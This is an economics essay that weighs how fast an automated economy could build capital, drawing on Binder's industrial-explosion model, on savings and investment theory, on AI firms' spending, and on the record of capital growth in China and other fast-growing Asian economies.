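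The model's industry averages can hide years of delay. Suppose a component makes up 2% of an industry's output today, but a machine-building economy needs it to make up 10%. The model treats the industry as already large enough, even though production of the component first has to grow fivefold. That takes 2.3 years if production can double every year and 7.2 years if it grows by 25% a year.

Binder has some evidence that such components could multiply quickly. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he extends the payback limit on solar panels to whole industries. He calculates how long an industry's capital takes to produce as much of the industry's product as was used to build that capital, including what suppliers used. With plants running as in an emergency, this takes about 18 days for iron and steel and 29 days for machine tools, which is far too short to constrain growth. The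 exception is electricity from solar panels, which takes about 19 months.

These figures are also averages, and they measure only how much of its own output an industry needs. A lithography machine, for example, may require very little of its own industry's output and still be very slow to build. Binder concedes in the same article that robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains than energy and could plausibly hold growth back more.

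### The dispute over chips

Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* compares the ways AI could speed up its own development and identifies chip production as probably the slowest to respond. A reader of Part 1 told Binder that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the hardest part of doubling physical capital, but on balance still expected rapid industrial growth.

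Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of capital to hold growth back. He was describing an economy that already had the best mix of industries, where he said a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He also doubted that chips would limit how fast today's economy could reach that mix, but said he had not investigated this in detail.

The reader was not persuaded and thought it all depended on whether enormous spending could speed up the expansion of a very complex industry with long lead times. The reader added that the limit might appear after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Someone else suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, because older designs don't need ASML's best machines.

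The reader has identified the right question. A small share of capital means that expanding chip production would use few resources, but it doesn't mean that the expansion would be quick. The timing suggestion is also sensible, because an economy can outgrow a scarce input for a while by taking it from less important uses. If supply is R times what the growing industries need at first, the economy grows at a rate g, and the supply of the input grows at a slower rate h, the slack lasts for

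$$t = \frac{\ln R}{g-h}$$

With R at 10, g at 0.60 and h at 0.20, the fast growth lasts 5.8 years, long enough for the economy to double five times. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as the scarce input, unless engineers find a substitute for that input or a way to use less of it.

For chips, R depends mainly on how much computing an AI worker needs. Companies were deploying roughly 20 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, according to an interview that year with the chip analyst Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. That would run about 1.7 million of Binder's standard servers, which draw about 12 kilowatts each. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, those servers could do the work of about 220 million people, more than the whole American workforce. If matching a person takes a hundred times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's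 range, they could replace only about 2 million people. Chips would be plentiful at the start of the transition if the central estimate is right, but would probably be the main limit on it if the higher figure is.

It is less clear how fast chip production could then grow. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt think a large expansion is plausible, but find that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that new chip factories could supply more than 10³⁶ calculations in total by 2034. Full automation would remove that shortage. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, the Samsung engineer accepts that AI could also train technicians quickly, but still expects specialist suppliers to hold up ASML, which makes about 65 of its most advanced machines a year.

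Recent experience supports the sceptics, at least in the short run. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, rising prices drove most of the growth in chip sales in 2026, while sales in constant dollars grew by 11% and chip equipment grew slowly. Spending raises prices before it raises output. However, an automated economy wouldn't depend on scarce human specialists, as those suppliers still do.

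Transformers and other grid equipment are much simpler than chips but may be a more immediate problem. Binder's delays leave out order backlogs, which is reasonable in steady growth. During the transition, however, a shortage of the right factories would cause backlogs, and a shortage of grid equipment would hold up utilities, which already limit the pace of growth.

### Which way the assumptions lean

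Binder's planner knows every industry's needs years ahead, so it never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would have to guess, and would bid against one another for the same machinery and builders. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first and idle factories to reopen. More people might work in factories during the boom. High prices would steer investment towards the scarcest goods, as the planner does, but only after shortages appeared. Owners who feared that prices would soon collapse might also choose not to expand.

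The model also starts with automation already mature. In practice, investors would need time to trust the technology, and the first robot-built factories would probably take longer to build than later ones. The planner also expands energy supply with today's methods, which rely heavily on fossil fuels. Part 1 estimates that replacing those fuels throughout the economy would raise electricity demand by 42% even without any growth. Part 2 has no results for a transition that also replaces fossil fuels, but such a transition would certainly take longer than the table suggests.

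Other assumptions make the transition look too slow. The model holds technology fixed, although millions of AI researchers would presumably improve it. It also starts from the American economy of 2017, but by the time machines can do all human work, companies will probably have built many more robot factories, chip plants and power stations. The United States also imports much of its machinery, while the world as a whole makes all the machinery it uses, so the world probably starts closer to the right mix of industries than the model does.

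The optimistic assumptions mostly affect the first few years, when factories are still in the wrong industries and investors know least. Better technology would matter more later. The first doubling therefore seems more likely to take more than Binder's four to five years than less, unless a long investment boom has enlarged the machinery, chip and power industries before full automation arrives.

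## Whether savers and investors would pay for it

Binder's planner reinvests as much as the machine makers can absorb. In a market economy, the owners of the new factories would have to pay for them, and they could spend the money on themselves instead. They would also have to commit it before they knew what the factories would earn.

### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how much a nation should save. The modern version of his answer compares a dollar spent today with a dollar invested and spent later. Investing yields more dollars, but people value each later dollar less, because they are impatient and because an extra dollar matters less to them once they are richer.

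Economists use a number, η, to describe how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer. A higher η means a stronger aversion to uneven consumption. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 2 to the power η, to half its previous value if η is 1, about 35% if η is 1.5 and a quarter if η is 2.

Suppose investments return r a year, impatience lowers the value of later consumption by ρ a year, and consumption grows at a rate g. Waiting then multiplies a saver's dollars at the rate r, while the value of each dollar falls at the rate ρ + ηg. If r is larger, people save more now, which makes their consumption grow faster. They stop adjusting when the two rates are equal, so

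$$g = \frac{r-\rho}{\eta}$$

In a fully automated economy, the return on capital, r, doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so output and capital can grow at rate g indefinitely. The return then equals the fastest rate at which the economy can reproduce itself.

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts that return at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, and Binder calculates that people's saving choices would lower growth to between 0.32 and 0.57. These results fit an impatience of about 10% a year and an η of about 1.5. With those values, the rule gives (0.95 − 0.10) / 1.5, or 0.57, for the higher return and 0.33 for the lower one, which matches Binder's 0.32 except for rounding. People would consume a little under half of net output, and the economy would still grow by 38% to 77% a year.

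The lower figure leaves little room for error. The next table shows continuous growth rates for other preferences, and the threshold for explosive growth is again 0.26. The first column of results uses 0.45, Binder's figure for an economy that runs on solar panels and batteries, before construction delays.

| Impatience | η | Return of 0.45 | Return of 0.59 | Return of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
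| 2% | 1 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.43 |

Binder thinks η lies between about 1 and 2. He cites a survey by Drupp and colleagues (2018), who asked more than 200 economists what value to use in such calculations. The most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35.

Estimates of η from people's actual behaviour are often higher. Tomáš Havránek (2015) reviewed 2,735 published estimates of how strongly consumption growth responds to interest rates, and corrected for economists' tendency not to publish results that look wrong. Among people who own assets, a rise of one percentage point in the interest rate raised consumption growth by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, implying an η of about 3. At that value, a return of 59% a year would produce growth of only 18% a year. These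 estimates come from interest rates that moved by a few percentage points, so they are weak evidence about responses to a return that high. But they make it hard to treat an η of 1.5 as a cautious choice.

### Saving in the first years

Binder doubts that the Ramsey rule, which describes steady growth, is the right model for an economy that is changing quickly. For the transition, he instead sets a maximum saving rate and recalculates how long energy output takes to double. Consumption of each good may not fall below its present level, even if this means saving less than the maximum. The results below assume that plants run as they would in an emergency.

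| Maximum saving rate | First doubling, no delays | First doubling, half-year delay | Second doubling, half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

With no delays, the capital stock first doubles in less than six years even at a saving rate of 20%. Above a rate of about 70%, saving more does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings are already expanding as fast as they can.

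Saving affects the first doubling only moderately, but it matters more once those industries have grown. At a saving rate of 30%, the second doubling takes 3.2 years, an average growth rate of 24% a year. At 70% or more, it takes 1.9 years, an average of 44% a year. Whether growth later becomes explosive therefore depends heavily on saving.

People could save at high rates without living worse than they do today. If consumption stays at its present level while output grows, the saving rate in Binder's model passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. People would only have to delay raising their living standards, though Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption constant for that long. In a version where consumption also grows after the first year, energy output takes 3.2 years to double instead of 2.4.

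Economies that save 60% to 80% of their output would also overtake low savers in consumption within a few years, because they would be so much larger by then. This makes high saving easier to imagine than at today's growth rates, when a similar sacrifice would take decades to be rewarded.

### What would raise or lower saving

A higher return encourages saving, but it also makes savers richer, which weakens the effect. Under the Ramsey rule, people save a share (1 − ρ/r)/η of net output, where r is the return and ρ is impatience. With ρ at 10% and η at 1.5, they would save 22% at a return of 15% and 55% at a return of 59%. The share can't exceed 1/η, which is two-thirds when η is 1.5 and one-third when η is 3.

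Automation would also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who are mostly richer, and rich people save a larger share of their income. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would sharply reduce labour's share of income in almost every model they review. Suppose workers save 5% of their income and owners save 40%. If workers receive 60% of all income, the country saves 19% of its income. If workers' share falls to 5% and both groups keep saving at the same rates, the country saves 38%.

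Governments would probably tax capital owners to support people who had lost their wages. A 30% tax on the returns to capital would lower a return of 0.59 to 0.41. If recipients spent the proceeds, growth under Binder's preferences would fall from 0.33 to 0.21, or 23% a year. A government that invested the revenue on its citizens' behalf could avoid much of this loss, but would pay them less at first.

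Rivalry might push saving well above what households would choose. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. A government that noticed this could raise saving by decree or through taxes. China has invested more than 40% of its output for most of the past two decades. Firms competing for a market face similar pressure.

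But states in an arms race also spend output on weapons. A tank does not help build another factory, so output spent on tanks slows growth as much as output spent on consumer goods. Rivalry speeds up capital accumulation only to the extent that governments care more about being strong in five years than next year, and a government that fears an attack may put next year first.

People who expect to be rich, however, want to spend more now. Someone who is sure of consuming ten times as much in ten years, with an η of 1.5 and an impatience of 10% a year, would rather borrow than save at any annual interest rate below about 45%. This could reduce the supply of savings just when the first automated factories need funding. People who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more, though many of them have little to put aside.

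Limited household demand wouldn't necessarily stop growth, because firms also buy machines. But the machines must eventually serve some purpose their owners care about. After ten years of growth at 0.32 a year, consumption would be about 25 times its starting level, and with an η of 1.5 an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% of what it was worth at the start. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, η rises as people get richer and growth slows. It would slow less if owners wanted wealth for its own sake, or for power over others.

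Fear of catastrophe discourages saving in the same way as impatience, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not see. If people thought there was an 18% chance each year of a disaster that would make their savings useless, ρ would rise by 0.20. With a return of 0.59, growth would then be 0.19, or 21% a year. Binder accepts that the danger from powerful AI could raise ρ enough to matter. Fear of expropriation has a similar effect, but owners can also respond to it by moving their capital to a safer country.

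### Why investors might wait

Investors may want to delay even a project they expect to be profitable. A steelworks is worth little to anyone who doesn't want to make steel, so its owner can't undo the decision to build it. Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that waiting for more information is valuable when an investment can't be undone. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the idea into a general theory in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

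Suppose a factory costs 100 million dollars and would earn 10 million in its first year. At the end of that year, the investor will learn whether the factory's remaining earnings are worth 180 million or 60 million, which are equally likely. The interest rate is 10%. If the investor builds now, the first year's earnings plus the expected value of the remaining earnings will total 130 million at the end of the year. That is worth about 118 million today, so the expected profit is about 18 million.

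An investor who waits gives up the first year's earnings but can abandon the project if the news is bad. If the news is good, building then yields a profit of 80 million. A 50% chance of 80 million in a year is worth 36 million today. So the investor should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

In this example, building now is better only if the first year's earnings, minus a year's interest on the cost, exceed the expected loss from bad news, which is half of 40 million, or 20 million. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect the choice, because an investor who waits can still get it. Bernanke called this the bad news principle.

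High returns make waiting more expensive, but only if they exceed what the money could earn elsewhere. If automation raised the first year's earnings to 60 million and interest stayed at 10%, the investor should build at once, but if interest also rose to 60%, the investor should wait again. In the meantime, the money could go into projects that pay back sooner or that have other uses. But if investors doubted automation itself, or feared that a government would seize whatever they built, those worries would apply to most projects at once.

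Dixit and Pindyck's basic model gives an idea of how large the effect is. A project's value drifts up and down at random with a volatility of σ a year, without any expected trend, and the interest rate is r. The investor should wait until the value exceeds the cost by a factor of

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}, \qquad \beta=\frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

At an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%, a project must be worth twice its cost before anyone should build it. At an interest rate of 59%, that factor falls from 2 to 1.2, because a year's delay costs so much. If volatility also tripled to 60%, the factor would be 1.7.

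Competition doesn't necessarily remove this reluctance. An investor who waits may lose the market to a rival, which is a reason to hurry. But rivals also enter when times are good, which limits profits without reducing losses when times are bad. Dixit and Pindyck show that firms in a competitive industry still wait for a return above the cost of capital before they invest.

Waiting therefore seems more likely to delay the start of an expansion than to limit its eventual speed. The first automated factories would resolve much of investors' uncertainty, and investors would risk little by buying machines that repaid their cost within a year or two. But they could all wait for someone else to build first. Epoch AI's GATE simulation can include investors who are unsure whether automation will happen, but most of the growth estimates described so far leave out this uncertainty.

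### A boom that pays for itself

Optimism can also bring about the conditions that justify it. Caballero models how this could happen with AI. In the model, the return on capital stays constant for a while because AI adds labour as well as capital. Returns start to fall again when a shortage of data, computing power or organisational capacity stops firms from deploying more AI.

Workers in the model spend all they earn. As owners of capital become richer, they spend a smaller share of their wealth and accept lower returns. Together, these assumptions can give the economy two stable states. One has little capital, no AI and high interest rates. The other has much more capital, as much AI as firms can use, and low interest rates.

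A boom starts when investors come to believe that the economy is heading for the high-capital position. Share prices jump immediately, but the capital stock takes time to grow, so installed capital is worth more than it costs to replace and firms build more. Once they have enough capital, they start using AI in workers' jobs, and income shifts from wages to profits. The owners save much of the extra income, which eventually pushes interest rates down. Low interest rates justify the high share prices, so the investors' original belief proves correct.

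This is why a boom requires adjustment costs that are neither very low nor very high. When costs are low, the price of installed capital hardly rises, so investors don't make the capital gains that would sustain the boom. High costs would produce those gains, but only with implausibly high share prices.

In Caballero's logarithmic investment formula, capital grows at the rate ψ ln q − δ, where q is Tobin's q, ψ measures how readily firms invest, and δ is the depreciation rate. For capital to grow at a rate of 0.30 with depreciation of 0.05, q has to be only 1.04 if ψ is 10. If ψ is 0.5, q has to be 2.0, which is high but imaginable. It has to reach the implausible 33 of the earlier example only if ψ is as low as 0.1.

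A boom of this kind can collapse without any change in the technology. Disappointing news about AI, a financial shock or a change of mood lowers share prices, and firms stop building. Old capital then wears out faster than firms replace it, profits shrink, and owners save less. Interest rates stay high, which makes the lower share prices seem justified, and the economy returns to where it started.

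Even without a panic, the high-capital position may not exist. A May 2026 version of Caballero's paper shows that large government deficits, higher borrowing costs for AI firms or faster obsolescence of their equipment can remove it, because each raises the return that new capital must earn. There are some signs of higher borrowing costs. Caballero cites a Meta data-centre project whose debt paid at least one percentage point more than Meta's ordinary bonds.

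In the January version, investors' optimism proves correct, but Caballero has since changed the argument. In the June version, he finds that a low-capital economy would stay that way if shares were correctly priced, and that only a temporary overvaluation can move it. Investors overestimate their returns, and the investment they fund raises the capital stock past the point from which it would fall back. The economy keeps the capital after share prices come down, but the people who bought at the top lose money.

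Caballero presents the model as a demonstration of what is possible, not as evidence that the current boom works this way. The model also fits the years before full automation better than full automation itself. In the May version, if AI is productive enough, the low-capital position disappears and the economy accumulates capital without a wave of optimism. An economy as productive as those in Binder's tables would probably be in that situation. The earlier years, when AI can do some jobs and investors can't tell how many more it will be able to do, look more like the fragile case.

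### What AI firms' spending implies

What AI firms already spend gives some idea of what their managers expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to work out how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to make sense. The five firms invested 155 billion dollars in 2022. Their total for 2024 to 2027 is 2,452 billion dollars, three-quarters of which is forecast spending for 2026 and 2027.

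They assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that investment in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The firms then had 155 / 0.25, or 620 billion dollars of capital. In the model, the amount of capital a firm wants rises in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of B, firms enlarge their capital by the same factor in the first year, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

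$$\frac{2452}{620} = (B-1) + 0.25 + 3\times 0.25\,B$$

The solution is B = 2.7, so the spending makes sense if AI capital has become 2.7 times as productive. The required rate of return does not affect this result, as long as that rate hasn't changed.

This equation assumes there are no adjustment costs, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Without those costs, firms acquire all the extra capital in 2024, but their actual spending rises every year. Capital bought in 2027 has had less time to wear out, so the same total spending leaves firms with more of it. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculate that later purchases would imply a factor of 3.4 to 5.0.

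From 2029 onwards they do add gradual adjustment, with firms closing a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. This doesn't change their estimate of 2.7 for B, because they derived it from 2024–2027. Applying the same rule to those years would raise B to about 3.5.

The usual quadratic adjustment costs would describe these firms poorly. Wachter and Wachter point out that such costs would make investment peak just after a single jump in productivity and then fall each year, but the firms' investment has accelerated. They suggest that manufacturing lead times and power supplies may explain the difference. The firms may also have become more optimistic each year, in which case there was no single jump to estimate.

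If a quarter of the money went to higher prices caused by scarcity rather than to extra equipment, the firms' purchases would correspond to a B of only 2.1. But firms that knowingly paid those prices would have to expect each server to earn more than the calculation assumes, which would raise the estimate again.

All of this measures what managers believe. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, notes that the estimate is too high if firms are building too much, whether by mistake or to shut out rivals. When each firm hopes to take most of the market, each firm's plans can be sensible given its hopes even though their total investment is far too large. Wachter and Wachter tested one version of this possibility by treating each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied factors still ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the firms' plans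 require a large increase in productivity even under this assumption.

Uncertainty also raises the return that savers demand, partly because AI shares would pay the most in a boom, when their owners would already be rich and an extra dollar would matter least to them. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, if investors are moderately risk-averse, this could raise the extra return that shares must offer over safe assets by up to three percentage points. An increase of that size would discourage many investments today, but it is small compared with returns of 60%.

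The spending doesn't show that investors expect explosive growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI accounted for about 3% of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity adds just 5% to GDP by 2030. In their most extreme scenario, two more jumps of the same size follow in 2029 and 2030. GDP is then 58% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 7% of extra growth a year from 2024 to 2030.

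## How fast China and other catching-up countries built capital

Real governments have also tried to build capital quickly, with human workers and far less foresight than Binder's planner. A few kept their capital stocks growing by 12% or 13% a year for a decade, but none came near 30%. The implications for an automated economy depend on what held them back, since automation would remove some limits, such as a shortage of workers, but not others.

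### How economists estimate a capital stock

Nobody counts all of a country's factories, roads and machines. Economists estimate their value by adding up past investment and subtracting wear, a method known as perpetual inventory:

$$K_{t+1} = (1-\delta)K_t + I_t$$

Here I is a year's gross investment at constant prices. The Penn World Table, a database that economists use to compare countries, applies the method separately to nine types of asset, because computers wear out faster than buildings.

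The sum needs a capital stock for the first year, and few countries have a reliable one. *Capital in the Penn World Table 8.0* (2013), a blog post on an earlier edition, describes the usual choices as essentially arbitrary. The most common is to assume that the economy had already been growing steadily at some rate g, which gives

$$K_0 = \frac{I_0}{g+\delta}$$

If a country invested 100 units in the first year and 5% of its capital wears out each year, its starting stock is 1,111 units with an assumed growth rate of 4% and 1,429 units with a rate of 2%.

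The latest edition of the Penn World Table gives South Korea a capital stock that looks oddly high for 1953, at 5.2 years of output. That is well above the American ratio today, although a three-year war had just destroyed much of what South Korea owned. The figure comes from dividing *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea* by *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*, both from FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

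Such errors fade as the original capital wears out. At 5% depreciation, what remains of the stock assumed for 1953 makes up less than 3% of South Korea's total in 1986. But Singapore's data start in 1960, and what remains of the assumed stock is still about half of the total in 1966, when the country's fastest decade began. FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Singapore* shows growth of 13% a year over that decade. If the true starting stock was half the assumed one, growth was 16% a year, and if it was 50% larger than assumed, growth was 11%.

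Economists also disagree about what to count as capital. In *Economic Growth, 1947–73* (1980), Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson found that Japan's private capital stock grew by 8.5% a year between 1960 and 1973. In *The Growth Experience of Japan* (1995), Inoue gives 11.8% for 1961–65 and 13.4% for 1966–70. The 8.5% figure includes land, which hardly grows. When Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson gave more weight to assets that yield more each year, such as machinery, they found growth of 11.5%.

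Many economists also distrust the official statistics behind China's figures. Earlier editions of the Penn World Table reflected these doubts, but the latest follows the official numbers, according to BBVA Research's *A shift-share analysis of productivity growth* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group, by contrast, estimated that China's economy shrank in 2022. In a separate OECD series, reported on CEIC's *China GDP* page, China's productive capital grew fastest in 2010, at 13.2%, while the Penn World Table shows a recent peak of 14.3% in 2009. This difference of about one percentage point doesn't affect any of the arguments below.

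### The fastest decades on record

The next table shows capital stock growth in each country's fastest decade. The Chinese figures come from FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*, the Japanese growth rate from Inoue, and the American one from Christensen, Cummings and Jorgenson. The investment shares for Japan, Singapore and the United States are at international prices, from FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Japan* and the matching series for the other two countries. The shares for South Korea and China are approximate and use national prices.

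| Economy | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time | Investment as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Recent years | about 3–4% | 18–23 years | about 27% |
| United States | 1960–73 | 3.0% | 23 years | 22–24% (in 1950–56) |
| South Korea | 1986–96 | 12.2% | 6.0 years | 30–40% |
| Japan | 1961–70 | 12.6% | 5.8 years | 28–39% |
| China | 2002–12 | 12.9% | 5.7 years | 37–47% |
| Singapore | 1966–76 | 13.2% | 5.6 years | 33–46% (in 1960–66) |

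The world figure is a rough estimate from the accumulation rule, assuming capital is worth 3 to 3.5 years of output. The American row covers a long boom, and capital may have grown faster in a single decade. Growth in American capital has since slowed further, to 1.7% a year between 2019 and 2023, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for United States*. Public capital grew quickly while the country was building its interstate highways, but still only by 4.4% a year from 1959 to 1969, according to IMF data in DBnomics' *Public capital stock at constant 2011 national prices*.

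Capital stocks grew faster in some single years, by 17.1% in South Korea in 1978 and 17.9% in Singapore in 1971. Singapore averaged 17% a year for three years running, the fastest sustained growth in these data, although uncertainty about its starting stock affects that figure too.

Capital grew at similar rates in the four Asian economies during their best decades, even though one is a city and another has more than a billion people. They may all have hit the same physical limit on how fast capital can be built. A more ordinary explanation is that all four invested 30% to 45% of their output and began with little capital per worker, so the accumulation rule produces similar growth rates. China's case offers the most detailed evidence for choosing between these explanations.

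### China since 1952

On paper, China's capital stock grew fastest during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly. It grew by 12% in 1958 and a record 16% in 1959, but output rose by less than 1% in 1959, according to FRED's *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for China*. The campaign had taken farmers off the land to smelt steel, much of it useless, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. By 1962 the capital stock was shrinking.

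China's long expansion began with the market reforms of 1978, when it was already investing nearly 40% of its output. The share fell to about a third in the early 1980s, peaked at about 47% in 2011 and has since gradually fallen to a little over 40%. Between 1978 and 2023 the capital stock grew 76-fold, an average of 10.1% a year. Output grew fastest in 1984, by about 15%, and grew by about 14% in both 1992 and 2007.

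Most of the money went into construction. China built urban housing for several hundred million people who moved from the countryside. It also built motorways, ports and power stations, and after 2008 a high-speed railway network that is now longer than all others combined. Annual steel output quadrupled between 2002 and 2012. China also built on a larger scale than the smaller Asian economies. At the Penn World Table's prices, it added more capital between 2014 and 2022 than the United States had in 2019.

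Domestic savings financed nearly all of China's investment. Households put their money in state-owned banks, which paid low interest and lent cheaply to state firms and builders. Companies reinvested their profits. Local governments sold land to developers and borrowed through companies they had set up to do so. Foreign firms brought useful technology but supplied only a small part of the funds. China saved more than it invested, and in 2007 it lent about 10% of its output abroad.

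China already had one of the largest construction programmes in history when the world economy slumped in late 2008, and its government responded by telling banks to lend and local authorities to build. Growth of the capital stock rose from 12.4% in 2008 to 14.3% in 2009. Assuming 5% depreciation, this implies that gross investment increased by about 25% in a single year.

Much of the later investment was less useful. Developers built millions of flats that stand empty, and Evergrande, the largest developer, defaulted in 2021. Steelmakers expanded so far beyond demand that the government ordered mills to close. The capital stock grew by 9.1% a year between 2013 and 2023 while official output grew by about 6%, so output per unit of capital fell by about a quarter. If the official figures exaggerate output, the fall was larger. The perpetual inventory method also values an empty tower at what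 it cost to build, so useful capital must have grown more slowly than the measured stock.

By 2023, China's capital stock growth had slowed to 7.2%. In the OECD series, growth was 6.6% in 2024 and is forecast to be 6.3% in 2025. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s focus on total factor productivity reshapes China economy* predicts that even this pace will be hard to maintain as the population ages and saves less. The workforce has shrunk by more than 20 million people since 2016.

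### Growth through accumulation

Economists attribute the growth that extra capital and labour can't explain to total factor productivity, which covers better technology and better use of a country's resources. In FRED's *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for China*, productivity rose 3.4-fold between 1956 and 2021. China's capital stock rose 282-fold over the same period.

According to *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994), output in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had grown at almost unprecedented rates, but investment had also doubled, tripled or even quadrupled as a share of output. South Korea had invested only 12% to 17% of its output in the mid-1950s, according to FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities*. People had also moved into paid work and out of farming. After allowing for all this, Young found productivity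 growth no faster than rich countries and Latin America had achieved over equally long periods. Singapore's government, which supplied data for the paper, disagreed with most of his analysis and all of his conclusions, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

Kim and Lau reached a similar conclusion with a different statistical method. *Economic Growth in East Asia* reproduces their figures, in which capital accounts for 72% of growth in Taiwan, 67% in South Korea and 55% in Singapore over roughly 1960 to 1990, compared with 24% in the United States.

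Growth driven by high investment slows if labour can't keep pace with capital. A New York Fed (2023) appendix on China's prospects calls high investment "a self-limiting path to growth". Output per unit of capital falls until investment is only enough to keep capital growing in line with output. At that point the capital stock is worth s/(g + δ) years of output. With an investment share (s) of 41%, output growth (g) of 5% and depreciation (δ) of 5%, capital would settle at 4.1 years of output and also grow by 5% a year. On these assumptions, China's capital growth would still fall by about two percentage points.

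Japan went through a similar decline earlier. It invested an average of 34% of its output in 1966–70 and 37% in 1976–80, yet growth in its capital stock fell from 13.4% a year to 6.6%, by Inoue's figures. Pre-tax profits fell from 40% of the value of the capital stock in the late 1960s to 23% in the late 1970s and 16% in the early 1990s. Diminishing returns would produce this pattern, but Inoue suggests that weaker demand may have caused the slowdown in investment. Productivity grew about as fast from the late 1970s until the late 1980s as it had in the early 1960s.

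Some of Japan's investment was wasted from the start. The government kept rice prices high, so farmers could profit from buying machinery. Farm capital grew by 12.1% a year between 1966 and 1970, while farm output fell by 2.2% a year.

The Soviet Union is the older and harsher example. From 1928 Stalin's government forced up investment by holding down consumption and seizing grain from newly collectivised farms, which led to a famine that killed millions. Foreign engineers designed many of the first large plants, which used imported machines. Industry grew very fast in the 1930s and again after the Second World War. Growth slowed from the 1960s, although the state kept investing heavily. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer argued in 1995 that capital had been a poor substitute for labour in Soviet industry, so new machines added less and less once there were few new workers to run them.

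Full automation would end such shortages of workers, so any slowdown they caused is not evidence of how fast capital would grow afterwards. But building with robots would not have prevented the waste, because officials and subsidised farmers chose those projects.

### What set China's pace

The accumulation rule splits the speed of China's capital growth into two factors, the share of output invested and the output per unit of capital. Between 2002 and 2012 the capital stock grew by 12.9% a year. About 5% of the stock also wore out each year, so China built new capital worth 17.9% of the existing stock annually. It invested about 43% of its output over the decade, so output per unit of capital, A, was 0.179 / 0.43, or 0.42 a year.

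The same calculation for the United States in 2019–23 gives new capital worth 6.7% of the stock. With an investment share of about 21.5%, A is 0.31. China built 2.7 times as much relative to its existing stock. About 70% of that difference (measured in logarithms) comes from China's investment share, which was twice as high, and the other 30% comes from its higher A.

By 2023 China's investment share was about 41% and its A had fallen to about 0.30. If A had stayed at 0.42, the capital stock would still have been growing by about 12% a year. The fall in A, rather than lower saving, therefore accounts for nearly all of the slowdown since the peak decade. These figures are approximate because the depreciation rate is assumed and the prices of machines and buildings have changed relative to other goods.

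With an A of 0.42, China would have had to invest 83% of its output to grow 30% a year. At its actual investment share, it would have needed an A of 0.81. No country in the table came close to either value, so saving and A are enough to explain why none of them reached 30%. A shared physical speed limit isn't needed to explain their similar growth rates, though one could still exist at a higher rate.

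Saving was not always the tighter constraint. In 2007 China lent 10% of its output abroad. If it had invested that output at home, and had bought capital at the normal price, its capital stock would have grown by nearly 17% that year instead of 12.5%. The government preferred to hold down the currency and build up foreign reserves. Perhaps it also doubted that builders could handle so much extra investment at once, but the investment surge of 2009 suggests that they could have handled a good part of it.

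### Whether adjustment costs were binding

These data are poorly suited to detecting adjustment costs. They count a botched installation as capital at its full cost. If a plant loses a month's production while fitting new machines, the loss lowers output but is not recorded as investment.

Large adjustment costs should still show up in output. With quadratic costs and an a of 2 years, a slightly cautious value from studies of firms, building new capital equal to 17.9% of its stock each year would have cost China the equivalent of 8% of its output on top of the investment itself, or 38% with an a of 10 years. China has since slowed to building 12.2% of its stock each year. At an a of 10, this should have cut the loss to 25% of output, raising output by about a tenth. Instead, output per unit of capital fell by a quarter. Waste and diminishing returns could have hidden the gain, but only if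 they were even worse than they appear.

Famine and political chaos explain the fall in Chinese productivity during the Great Leap Forward better than the cost of installing machines quickly. Productivity fell by 7% in 1959, when investment was at its height, but it fell by another 18% in 1961, when the capital stock had almost stopped growing.

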